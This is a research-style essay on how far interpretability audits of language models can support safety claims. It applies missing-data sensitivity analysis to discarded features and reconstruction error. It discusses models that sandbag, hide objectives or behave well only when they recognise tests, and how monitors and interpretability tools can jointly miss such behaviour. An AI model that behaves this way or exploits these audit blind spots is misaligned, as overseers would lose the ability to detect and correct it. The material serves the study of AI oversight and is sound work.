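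A single shift may be too crude when data are missing for several reasons. *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* used a survey of tuberculosis and HIV in which some people had no HIV test result. One analysis applied the same shift to all of them, and another varied the shift by whether they reported having HIV. *On the use of the not‐at‐random fully conditional specification (NARFCS) procedure* varied two shifts at once, for missing IQ scores at ages 8 and 15. The estimated link between gender and IQ at 15 hardly depended on the shift at age 8, but it fell by almost half when the researchers assumed the missing scores at 15 were 5 points lower than expected.

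An auditor could use separate assumptions for unread features and reconstruction error. Suppose 12 of the 30 untraced points come from unread features and 18 from error nodes. If p and q are the benign shares of the two parts, the answer is mostly benign when

12p + 18q ≥ 5

If p is at least 42%, this holds whatever the error nodes contain. So the auditor may be able to settle the question by reading more features, which is much easier than interpreting reconstruction error.

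A tipping point is informative only if we can judge whether reality could have reached it. The National Research Council advises treating a result as equivocal if a plausible shift would overturn it, and giving little weight to extreme assumptions. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, which concerns patients' own ratings of their health, recommends comparing the tipping point with the smallest difference in ratings that matters to patients. *Nonignorable missing data* warns against running a sensitivity analysis for its own sake, because an assumption such as "everyone who left the study died" can change the result greatly but be very unlikely.

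### Anchoring the shift in audits with known answers

Auditors need evidence about how much dropped features usually differ from the ones that are kept. Tax records provided similar evidence for the US earnings survey. The closest equivalent for an audit is a model with a planted behaviour, because researchers know what there is to find.

Suppose researchers plant behaviours in ten models and use their knowledge of the training to identify 60 features that contribute. An audit team that doesn't know about the behaviours then follows its usual procedure. It interprets 90% of all features but only 42 of the 60 relevant ones. Solving the formula above for ρ gives

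ρ = (18/42) × (0.9/0.1) ≈ 3.9

Relevant features are therefore about four times as common among dropped features as among interpreted ones. In a new audit with the same coverage, this estimate would support the claim that the team caught at least half of the relevant features, because it is below that claim's tipping point of 9, but it is too high to support a claim of 80%, which has a tipping point of 2.25.

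With only 60 features, the 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from about 2 to 7, and even that is too narrow if features from the same model tend to be lost together. It would be better to calculate ρ for each model separately and test the conclusion against the least favourable values.

The anchor may also not transfer to a new audit, because planted behaviours can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. If narrow fine-tuning makes a behaviour easier to read, ρ will be too low for a problem that developed gradually in ordinary training. If the dictionary was trained before the behaviour was planted, ρ may be too high for an audit whose dictionary was trained on the final model.

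The list of 60 relevant features is incomplete too, because researchers could include only features they recognised. If some relevant features are unreadable even to people who know the answer, the list omits the features that an audit is most likely to drop. If developers tune their auditing tools to do well on the planted models, their value of ρ will be too optimistic for other models.

The right assumption varies even between ordinary surveys, as the Slovenian plebiscite and US earnings examples showed. Auditors should therefore estimate ρ on models, dictionaries and prompts as similar as possible to those in the new audit. They should also publish the tipping point, so that readers who distrust the estimate can substitute their own.

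### When losses occur together

Most dangerous behaviour probably depends on several features, which should make it harder to miss completely. Suppose a mechanism uses three features and the audit drops each with probability 0.1. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. If the features are always lost or kept together, the chance is 0.1, or one in ten. The drop rate for individual features is the same in both cases, so an auditor who knows only that rate can't tell them apart.

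Even occasional shared losses make the audit much more likely to miss the whole mechanism. Suppose that in 5% of cases an unusual prompt causes the audit to lose all three features at once. In the other 95%, losses are independent, with a probability of 5.3% per feature, so each feature is still lost 10% of the time overall. The chance of losing the whole mechanism is then just over 5%, about 50 times what it would be if all losses were independent. Adding more features to the mechanism would barely reduce this chance, because the shared cause would remove them all.

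The audit also keeps all three features more often if they are kept or lost together (90% of the time) than if losses are independent (73%). An audit method with shared losses could therefore look better in demonstrations, where it either recovers a whole mechanism or obviously fails, and still be more likely to miss a mechanism entirely.

Losses probably often occur together, as they did on the disguised malware request, where nearly every node was an error node. Features for related concepts may also be hard to label for a shared reason. Auditors could use planted mechanisms to measure how much losses depend on each other, by counting how often several of a mechanism's features disappear at once. Without that measurement, one in ten is the safer assumption in this example.

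If an SAE and a probe each miss 10% of dangerous episodes, using both reduces the miss rate to 1% only if their failures are independent. They may not be, because an unfamiliar jailbreak could easily defeat both.

### Unseen causes

Another group of methods deals with unmeasured causes rather than missing outcomes. Such a cause could explain a link between two things researchers did measure. In an audit, an unread computation might both activate a feature and change the model's behaviour, which would make the feature look responsible for the change.

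*Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (2026) restates the statistician Paul Rosenbaum's method for matched pairs in which one member received a treatment and the other didn't. A parameter Γ limits how far an unseen cause could shift the odds of which member received the treatment. One member's probability of having received it could be as high as Γ/(1 + Γ), which is one-half when Γ is 1 and two-thirds when Γ is 2. The analyst then calculates the largest p-value that any arrangement of unseen causes could produce within that limit.

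For instance, an auditor might match 20 pairs of transcripts by task and length, with a feature for recognising tests active in only one transcript of each pair. Suppose the model behaves better in that transcript in 16 of the pairs. If the feature's activity were random within pairs and unrelated to behaviour, a result at least this strong would occur 0.6% of the time. The worst-case probability rises to 5.1% when Γ is 1.5 and to 15% when Γ is 2. By the usual 5% standard, an unseen computation that multiplied the odds by 1.5 could explain the result.

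*A Pilot Design for Observational Studies* (2019) stresses that Γ measures only how strong a hidden bias would have to be to change the conclusion, and that making matched pairs more alike can make a conclusion more robust. *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* (2020) reports that the standard bounds can greatly exaggerate a study's sensitivity to hidden bias when the unmeasured cause interacts with a measured one.

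Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, use two parameters. They study whether being injured in attacks on villages in Darfur changed people's attitudes to peace. People living near the centre of a village might have been injured more often and also have had different attitudes. Leaving out this factor biases the estimate by

bias = γδ

where γ is the difference in attitudes associated with living near the centre, and δ measures how much more often injured people lived there, after allowing for everything recorded. If γ were 0.2 on the attitude scale and δ were 0.3, the bias would be 0.06.

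Cinelli and Hazlett summarise the tipping point as a "robustness value". If the unseen causes explain less than this share of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome, they can't account for the whole effect. Researchers can also calculate an extreme case in which unseen causes explain all the remaining variation in the outcome.

They warn against the common shortcut of arguing informally that no unseen cause could be stronger than the strongest measured one, because the unseen cause may already have distorted the estimates for the measured ones. Auditors would make a similar mistake if they assumed that no dropped feature could matter more than the most influential feature they had read.

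An auditor who can intervene needs neither method. If the auditor steers the feature on one copy of a transcript and leaves another copy alone, unseen computation can't have influenced which copy received the change. The methods are more useful for records that nobody can rerun, or for comparing training snapshots, where many parts of the model changed at once. They aren't suited to testing whether an untraced mechanism exists, because they start from a link that researchers have already observed.

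### The direction of the reconstruction error

With survey data, the worst case is often all that researchers can calculate for the people who didn't answer. Auditors know the reconstruction error exactly on every prompt they run, so they can do better. Suppose they have a score for how strongly the model favours refusing over complying. The gradient g measures how the score responds to a small change in the activation. To a first approximation, the error ε changes the score by

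g · ε = ‖g‖ × ‖ε‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. If the gradient has length 0.5 and the error has length 10, the change can't exceed 0.5 × 10 = 5, which happens when they point in exactly the same direction.

A random error would change the score far less than an aligned one. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a fixed direction and a random one is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64. An error that would change the score by 5 if aligned would therefore typically change it by 5/64, or about 0.08, if its direction were random. If the score favours refusal by 2, an aligned error of this size could account for the refusal, but a random one almost certainly couldn't.

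The auditor doesn't have to choose between these assumptions, because the error vector is known and one backward pass through the model gives the gradient. The auditor can then take the dot product of the two. If it is 0.6, the error contributes nearly eight times as much as a random one typically would, but not enough to explain a score of 2.

Random noise is a risky default here too, because the error and the gradient may both lie mostly in a small part of the space. If that part had 100 dimensions, a random error would typically cause a change of 0.5 instead of 0.08.

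Assumptions matter even more when errors add up across tokens. Over 100 tokens with the same lengths, the combined effect could reach 500 in the worst case, but would typically be about 0.8 if the errors were random and independent. The auditor can calculate the actual total for the prompt.

Like attribution patching, this gives only a first-order estimate. An auditor could use it to find large contributions and then check them with a substitution test. Neither method shows what the error represents, and both apply only to prompts the auditor has run.

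### Proofs that cover the worst case

To guarantee a model's behavior on untested inputs, researchers have to prove a limit on what the unexplained part of the model could do on any of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 tiny models trained to pick the largest of four numbers. The models pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to.

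Running a model on every possible input proves its accuracy exactly but takes a lot of computation. A compact proof uses an explanation of the model to cover many inputs at once. It sets whatever the explanation leaves out to the values that would reduce accuracy most, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. Averaged over the models, four of their proofs gave these results:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
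|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the model into its main paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to group inputs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, but the guaranteed accuracy falls because the shorter proofs require more pessimistic assumptions. Some of the 102 proof strategies guaranteed an accuracy of almost zero.

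A bound can be loose because it combines worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose two parts of a model each contribute either 10 or −10 to a score, always with opposite signs, so their sum is always zero. A proof that finds the minimum of each part separately can only show that the sum is at least −20. Gross and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by grouping terms that vary together before taking the minimum.

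Small errors can cause the same problem. In these models, one pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next and determines most of the attention, so a simple approximation of the whole attention calculation is very accurate. But that calculation multiplies several matrices. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined as badly as possible, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

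The difficulty grows with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a proof based on a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one set of features to reconstruct several layers. If a layer can magnify a difference in its input by at most K, the error limit after that layer is

new limit = K × old limit + new error at this layer

If each layer can double the incoming error (K = 2) and adds a new error of 1, the bound after ten layers is 1,023, even if the real errors mostly cancel. The proof also has to allow for interactions between features. For the small language model in the study, the bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

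In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross explains why it is hard to prove that noise is harmless. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but checking this for a particular collection requires comparing every pair, unless the vectors have some known structure. Gross suggests training networks to suppress noise that does nothing, or arranging their parts so that favourable averages become guarantees. The 2024 paper suggests replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens, which would give an auditor a tighter result but no longer a proof.

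Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a weaker kind of guarantee for larger models. They limit a model's average prediction loss, with a chosen level of statistical confidence, by adding up

- the loss when the model runs on SAE reconstructions built from a fixed pool of features
- the average change in loss caused by using SAE reconstructions
- a penalty for inputs that need features outside the pool
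- a margin for sampling error.

The penalty treats every input that needs a feature outside the pool as if it did the greatest possible damage, much as Manski's bounds treat missing outcomes. That damage is about 20 bits per token with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a typical smoothing rule that keeps the loss finite. If 1% of inputs need such a feature, the penalty adds 0.2 bits to the limit.

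Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtained informative limits for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, but they count a limit as informative if it beats guessing every token with equal probability. In Llama, the limits were tighter at later layers, partly because fewer layers remained to magnify the error. The limits varied much less between layers in GPT-2.

Their guarantee is about average prediction, and they say explicitly that it doesn't cover whether individual features have a clear meaning. A rare deceptive behaviour could leave the average almost unchanged. In the interview, Gross says that compact proofs can give more weight to a chosen group of inputs without changing the method, but that the bounds might become much worse.

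## Which safety conclusions an audit can support

How much discarded features and reconstruction error matter depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. They hardly matter for showing that one feature affects one behaviour, but a claim that the model has no hidden objective depends almost entirely on what they contain. An objective the auditor hasn't found could be in that unread activity, or could appear only on prompts nobody ran.

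| Claim | Evidence needed | Assumption about the discarded part | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This feature affects this behaviour | Changing the feature changes the behaviour, and random changes of the same size don't | It doesn't cancel the effect on similar prompts | The effect disappears when the prompts are reworded |
| These features account for most of the behaviour | The behaviour survives with only these features active, and disappears without them | It contributes less than the features do and doesn't alter how they combine | Ablating the error nodes destroys the behaviour |
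| No dangerous computation occurred on these prompts | Probes on the full activations, a follow-up sample and limits on the error's effect | It contains nothing dangerous, or too little to change the output | One dangerous computation in a dropped feature or error node |
| The model has no hidden objective | The same evidence for every situation the model could face | It contains no such objective, even on untried prompts | One prompt that triggers the objective |

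### Claims about particular features

An auditor who can change a feature directly can show that it affects a behaviour, even without understanding the rest of the model. But this doesn't establish what the feature means, because a dictionary may have mixed a second concept into the same direction, and that concept could be causing the effect.

An attribution graph doesn't establish even this much. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe these graphs as a source of hypotheses about circuits, which researchers then test with interventions. Other contributors to the same review call the graphs "execution traces", because each covers a single prompt. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. To make a general claim, an auditor has to repeat the test on many prompts.

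It is harder to show that a set of features accounts for most of a behaviour. In the grammar circuits described earlier, the features could not perform the task without the residual stream's error nodes, so the claim would have failed there. Features can also reproduce the right output while misrepresenting how the model computes it. The review cites evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, whereas attribution graphs of the same task contain "lookup table" features for combinations of inputs.

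### Whether the effects of features add up

Explanations built from several features usually rely on the assumption that the features' effects add up. Suppose a model refuses a request if either of two features is active. If both are active, removing either one changes nothing, so an auditor who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If a refusal is scored as 1 and compliance as 0, the sum that best fits the four possible combinations predicts 0.25 with neither feature, 0.75 with either one and 1.25 with both, leaving a third of the variation unexplained.

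Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured this unexplained share in real models. For each prompt, they took the 16 strongest SAE features, kept or removed them in 384 random combinations, and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. They fitted a sum of single-feature effects to 256 of the combinations and tested it on the other 128.

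The typical unexplained share was above zero in all 57 settings tested, each with a specific model, layer and behaviour, but it was often small. It was about 2% for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, for example. Across the 18 main settings, the sums ranked the combinations almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual effects. Adding a term for every pair of features raised this to 0.996.

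Sums of separate effects did much worse at predicting the results of steering. The researchers took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B and added them in different combinations while the model answered 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The sums left 64% of the variation unexplained, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Including the effects of pairs reduced the unexplained variation to 39% and raised the correlation to 0.78. An auditor who has steered with several features separately therefore can't assume that their combined effect is the sum of their separate effects.

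The number of pairs to test grows quickly, from 120 for 16 features to 499,500 for 1,000. A good reconstruction score can't replace these tests. When Ma, Mei and Sala compared six SAEs at one site in a smaller Gemma model, reconstruction error had almost no relation to how far the combination chosen by summing individual effects fell short of the best one. Auditors can at least remove all the features in an explanation together and compare the result with the sum of their individual effects.

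The study covered tasks such as copying, grammar and recalling facts, and its results may not hold for deception or refusal. It also held the reconstruction error and all the other features fixed, so the results can't show whether the discarded part changes the effects of the features an auditor has read. For example, something in the error could switch off a refusal feature's influence on certain prompts, while that feature's effects still add up perfectly on every other prompt.

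### Claims that something is absent

An auditor can defend a narrow claim, such as "nothing we could recognise as an attempt to mislead the user changed these 200 answers". Probes, follow-up samples and the measured effect of the reconstruction error can all support this claim, and the auditor can estimate the failure rate of each. "No dangerous computation occurred" is too broad to test, because nobody can list every computation that would be dangerous.

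A claim about hidden objectives also covers prompts that nobody has run. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asks in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) how auditors could know that they hadn't missed a deceptive mechanism. He also asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

One reader replied that if 99.9% of a model were understood, developers could run only that part and wouldn't have to prove that the rest was safe. But another reader pointed out that no explaination so far accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the small part of a model it covered. Another objection was that the understood part might also be unsafe, because the exact strengths of features could carry information that their labels don't cover, and many computations that each make sense could combine in unexpected ways.

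The strongest claim auditors can support today about hidden objectives is how often their procedure finds planted ones. If it has found 18 of 20, they can report that record along with finding none in the new model. Readers can then judge how similar a natural objective would be to the planted ones.

### What researchers disagree about

Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts and point out that researchers can check what an SAE finds. If an SAE suggests that some concept makes headlines more popular, researchers can label the headlines for that concept directly, without relying on the feature, and are likely to notice if the SAE was wrong. This check doesn't cover concepts that the SAE never suggests. Peng and colleagues don't discuss using SAEs to certify that a concept is absent, but their argument gives auditors little reason to treat an empty list of worrying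 features as proof of safety.

Nanda thinks neither interpretability nor behavioural testing will give high reliability against superintelligent systems without a breakthrough. He loosely defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He used to see interpretability as a realistic path to that standard, but now thinks this view applies "an isolated demand for rigor" to behavioural tests while overlooking the errors in interpretability tools. He still wants developers to use interpretability as "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he didn't expect anything else to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive either.

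Nanda makes an exception for research done by large numbers of advanced AI systems, whose results he says he can't predict. These systems might, for instance, inspect every SAE feature in detail. That would cover the unread features but would not reduce the reconstruction error.

Others hope for much more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that looking inside models might let developers "systematically block all jailbreaks". In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks, partly because deep understanding is more likely to carry over to future models that work differently. He cites progress since 2022, when researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team has since explained similarly complex behaviours with about half a dozen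 channels and neurons.

But Gao's team got these circuits by training new models to be sparse, not by taking apart existing ones, and the parts of those models outside the chosen circuits are much harder to interpret. Gao also acknowledges that every current method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests of understanding. A reader objected that to answer even one question about a model correctly, you must show that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates the answer.

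So Gao and Nanda agree that current methods can't certify that a model is free of deception. They disagree about whether the unexplained part can shrink enough to change that, and about how useful partial understanding is in the meantime. On the second point, Marks thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. He contrasts this with "enumerative safety", a plan that needs an exhaustive and accurate account of the model, and says people who valued SAEs as a step towards that plan should be disappointed.

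Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes his team's move from complete reverse engineering to tasks with measurable results. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the dispute persists because the field has never agreed on what would count as success. In an audit, what counts as success depends on the claim being tested. Partial understanding can be enough to show that a feature affects a behaviour, but showing that something is absent requires the kind of completeness Gao is aiming for.

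### How developers word their findings

Anthropic's 2026 documents mostly present interpretability results as observations rather than guarantees. Its February report on sabotage risk and its Risk Report both put these results under the heading "Exploratory interpretability investigations."

The September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is similarly cautious in places. Anthropic lists ten patterns that its natural language autoencoder helped to reveal, including awareness of being tested and of having made something up, and concludes that none of them indicates "significant misalignment concerns". This conclusion doesn't cover patterns the investigators may have missed.

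Other wording describes the model instead of the search. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 "shows no new concerning alignment properties". The sentence summarizes many kinds of evidence, but a reader could easily take it to mean that no such properties exist. "We found no new concerning properties" would be more accurate. Anthropic describes the search in the September card, where it writes that its monitoring "did not find any instances" of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

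In the September card, Anthropic says its interpretability work analysed transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, and that all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. It doesn't report how many transcripts it analysed, what share of the tokens the investigator examined, or how often the tool's descriptions leave out something important.

A separate check for sandbagging, which used only the text of the transcripts, is easier to evaluate. Anthropic randomly sampled 500 transcripts from biological and chemical tests of a version of the model without the usual safety training, and 300 from cybersecurity tests. A grading model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the grader recognises every case, these results imply that the true rate is probably below 0.6% in the first group and 1% in the second.

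Some other cards include more detail. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used an SAE on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that about 24% of training episodes in certain coding environments involved hidden awareness of being graded. That figure is the share of episodes in which the tool detected such awareness, and it doesn't show how many cases the tool missed. If the tool missed half the cases and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 48%.

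Anthropic is more open about gaps in its behavioural tests. It acknowledges in the September card that its automated audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and of situations with several AI agents, and that outside evaluators, not its internal tests, caught several recent incidents. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because those incidents had made it less certain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. Raising the rating is a reasonable response to missing information, but a tipping point would show readers how much hidden risk each rating allows for.

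### When behavioural tests add independent evidence

Nanda values interpretability partly as a "de-correlated signal", meaning that it should fail in different cases from other methods. The chance that a behavioural test and an interpretability tool both miss a problem is

P(both miss) = P(test misses) × P(tool misses, given that the test missed)

Suppose the test misses 20% of problems and the tool misses 30%. If their failures are independent, 6% of problems get past both. If the tool instead misses 80% of the problems the test misses, adding it reduces the miss rate only from 20% to 16%.

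The procedure for Mythos 5.1 is an extreme case because Anthropic applied the interpretability tool only to transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged. The tool therefore could not catch an episode that the monitoring missed, though it could still help to explain the flagged ones. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had avoided this problem by using features to flag transcripts.

Behavioural evidence and evidence from a model's activations can complement each other. In one simulated conversation, Mythos 5.1 spent many months talking to an emotionally dependent user and repeatedly encouraged them to seek other support. A behavioural test would count this as a success. But the tool's descriptions of the model's activations included "reward-model scoring example", although nobody in the conversation had mentioned grading. If the description is right, the good behaviour is weaker evidence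 about how the model would treat a real user.

There is also a general reason to expect some independence. A reader of Nanda's post noted that companies put much more effort than academic researchers do into shaping what a model writes, so its internal activity may reveal more than its text. This advantage could disappear if developers also trained the model to satisfy the interpretability tool.

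Both methods can still miss the same problem. If a model misbehaves only after a rare trigger, and no test includes the trigger, neither the text nor the activations will reveal the misbehaviour. Auditors can estimate how much the two methods' failures overlap by running the interpretability tool on a random sample of transcripts that the monitor didn't flag. They can also plant behaviours in a model, see which ones behavioural tests miss, and report how many of those the tool finds.

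### A reporting standard

Clinical trials offer a model for reporting what is missing. The National Research Council's guidance, introduced earlier, asks investigators to specify in advance how they will handle missing data, and to make sensitivity analysis part of the main report. Trial reports also usually show how many patients dropped out of each treatment group and why. An audit report could adapt these practices as follows:

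- **Claim and filters.** Before looking at the results, the auditors write down the exact claim, the prompts and layers they will examine, the rules for dropping features, and the finding that would defeat the claim. Otherwise they could adjust a threshold until a worrying feature disappears.
- **Losses by type of prompt.** They report separately how much influence comes from read features, dropped features and reconstruction error for each type. An overall average could hide heavy losses on the most suspicious prompts.
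- **Follow-up sample.** They state how they drew the sample, what they found, how many items remained unreadable, and how reliably the examiners recognised known examples.
- **Tipping point.** They publish it for each type of prompt, with any evidence about how plausible it is.

In a hypothetical audit, a model behaved honestly in 300 staged temptations to hide a mistake. The auditors wrote in their draft report, "We found no evidence that the model's honesty depends on recognising tests." Under the standard, they would have stated a more precise claim in advance, that the model would still prefer the honest answer on these prompts if it didn't recognise a test.

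They measure this preference as the logarithm of the odds of an honest answer over a misleading one, so a positive score favours honesty. They then estimate how much each part of the computation contributes:

| | Short conversations | Long coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of transcripts | 240 | 60 |
| Read features for recognising tests | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Other read features | +3.0 | +0.9 |
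| Discarded part, towards honesty | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| Discarded part, against honesty | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Total preference for honesty | 4.0 | 1.5 |

In the short conversations, the claim holds even if everything discarded that favours honesty comes from recognising tests. Removing that and the known test features would lower the score from 4.0 to 2.0. In the coding sessions, the same assumption lowers it from 1.5 to −0.6, and the model would prefer to mislead. The tipping point is 1.2 of the 1.8, or two-thirds. (A single error node could also contain opposing parts that cancel out, so the true worst case may be worse.)

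The auditors then follow up on the coding sessions, where dropped features supply 0.7 of the 1.8 and error nodes supply 1.1. They draw 200 dropped features, each with a chance of selection proportional to its contribution. Of these, 20 represent tests, 150 represent something else, and 30 remain unreadable. If all the unreadable ones also represent tests, the share is 25%, with an upper confidence limit of about 31%. Dropped features then supply at most about 0.22 of the 1.2 needed to overturn the claim. The error nodes would have to supply the other 0.98, which is 89% of their push towards honesty.

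Finally, the auditors suppress all the known test features at once to check whether their effects are additive. In the short conversations, the combined effect matches the sum of the individual effects, but in the coding sessions the score falls by 0.6 instead of the expected 0.3. The error nodes now need to supply only 0.68 of their 1.1, so the tipping point drops from 89% to 62%. Further interactions with the discarded part could lower it again.

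The revised report would read: "In the short conversations, we estimate that the model would have stayed honest on average if it had not recognised that it was being tested, even under our most pessimistic assumption about the discarded part. In the long coding sessions, this conclusion fails if test recognition accounts for 62% or more of the reconstruction error's push towards honesty. We have no evidence that rules this out. We did not test other kinds of prompts, and these results do not show whether the model has a hidden objective."
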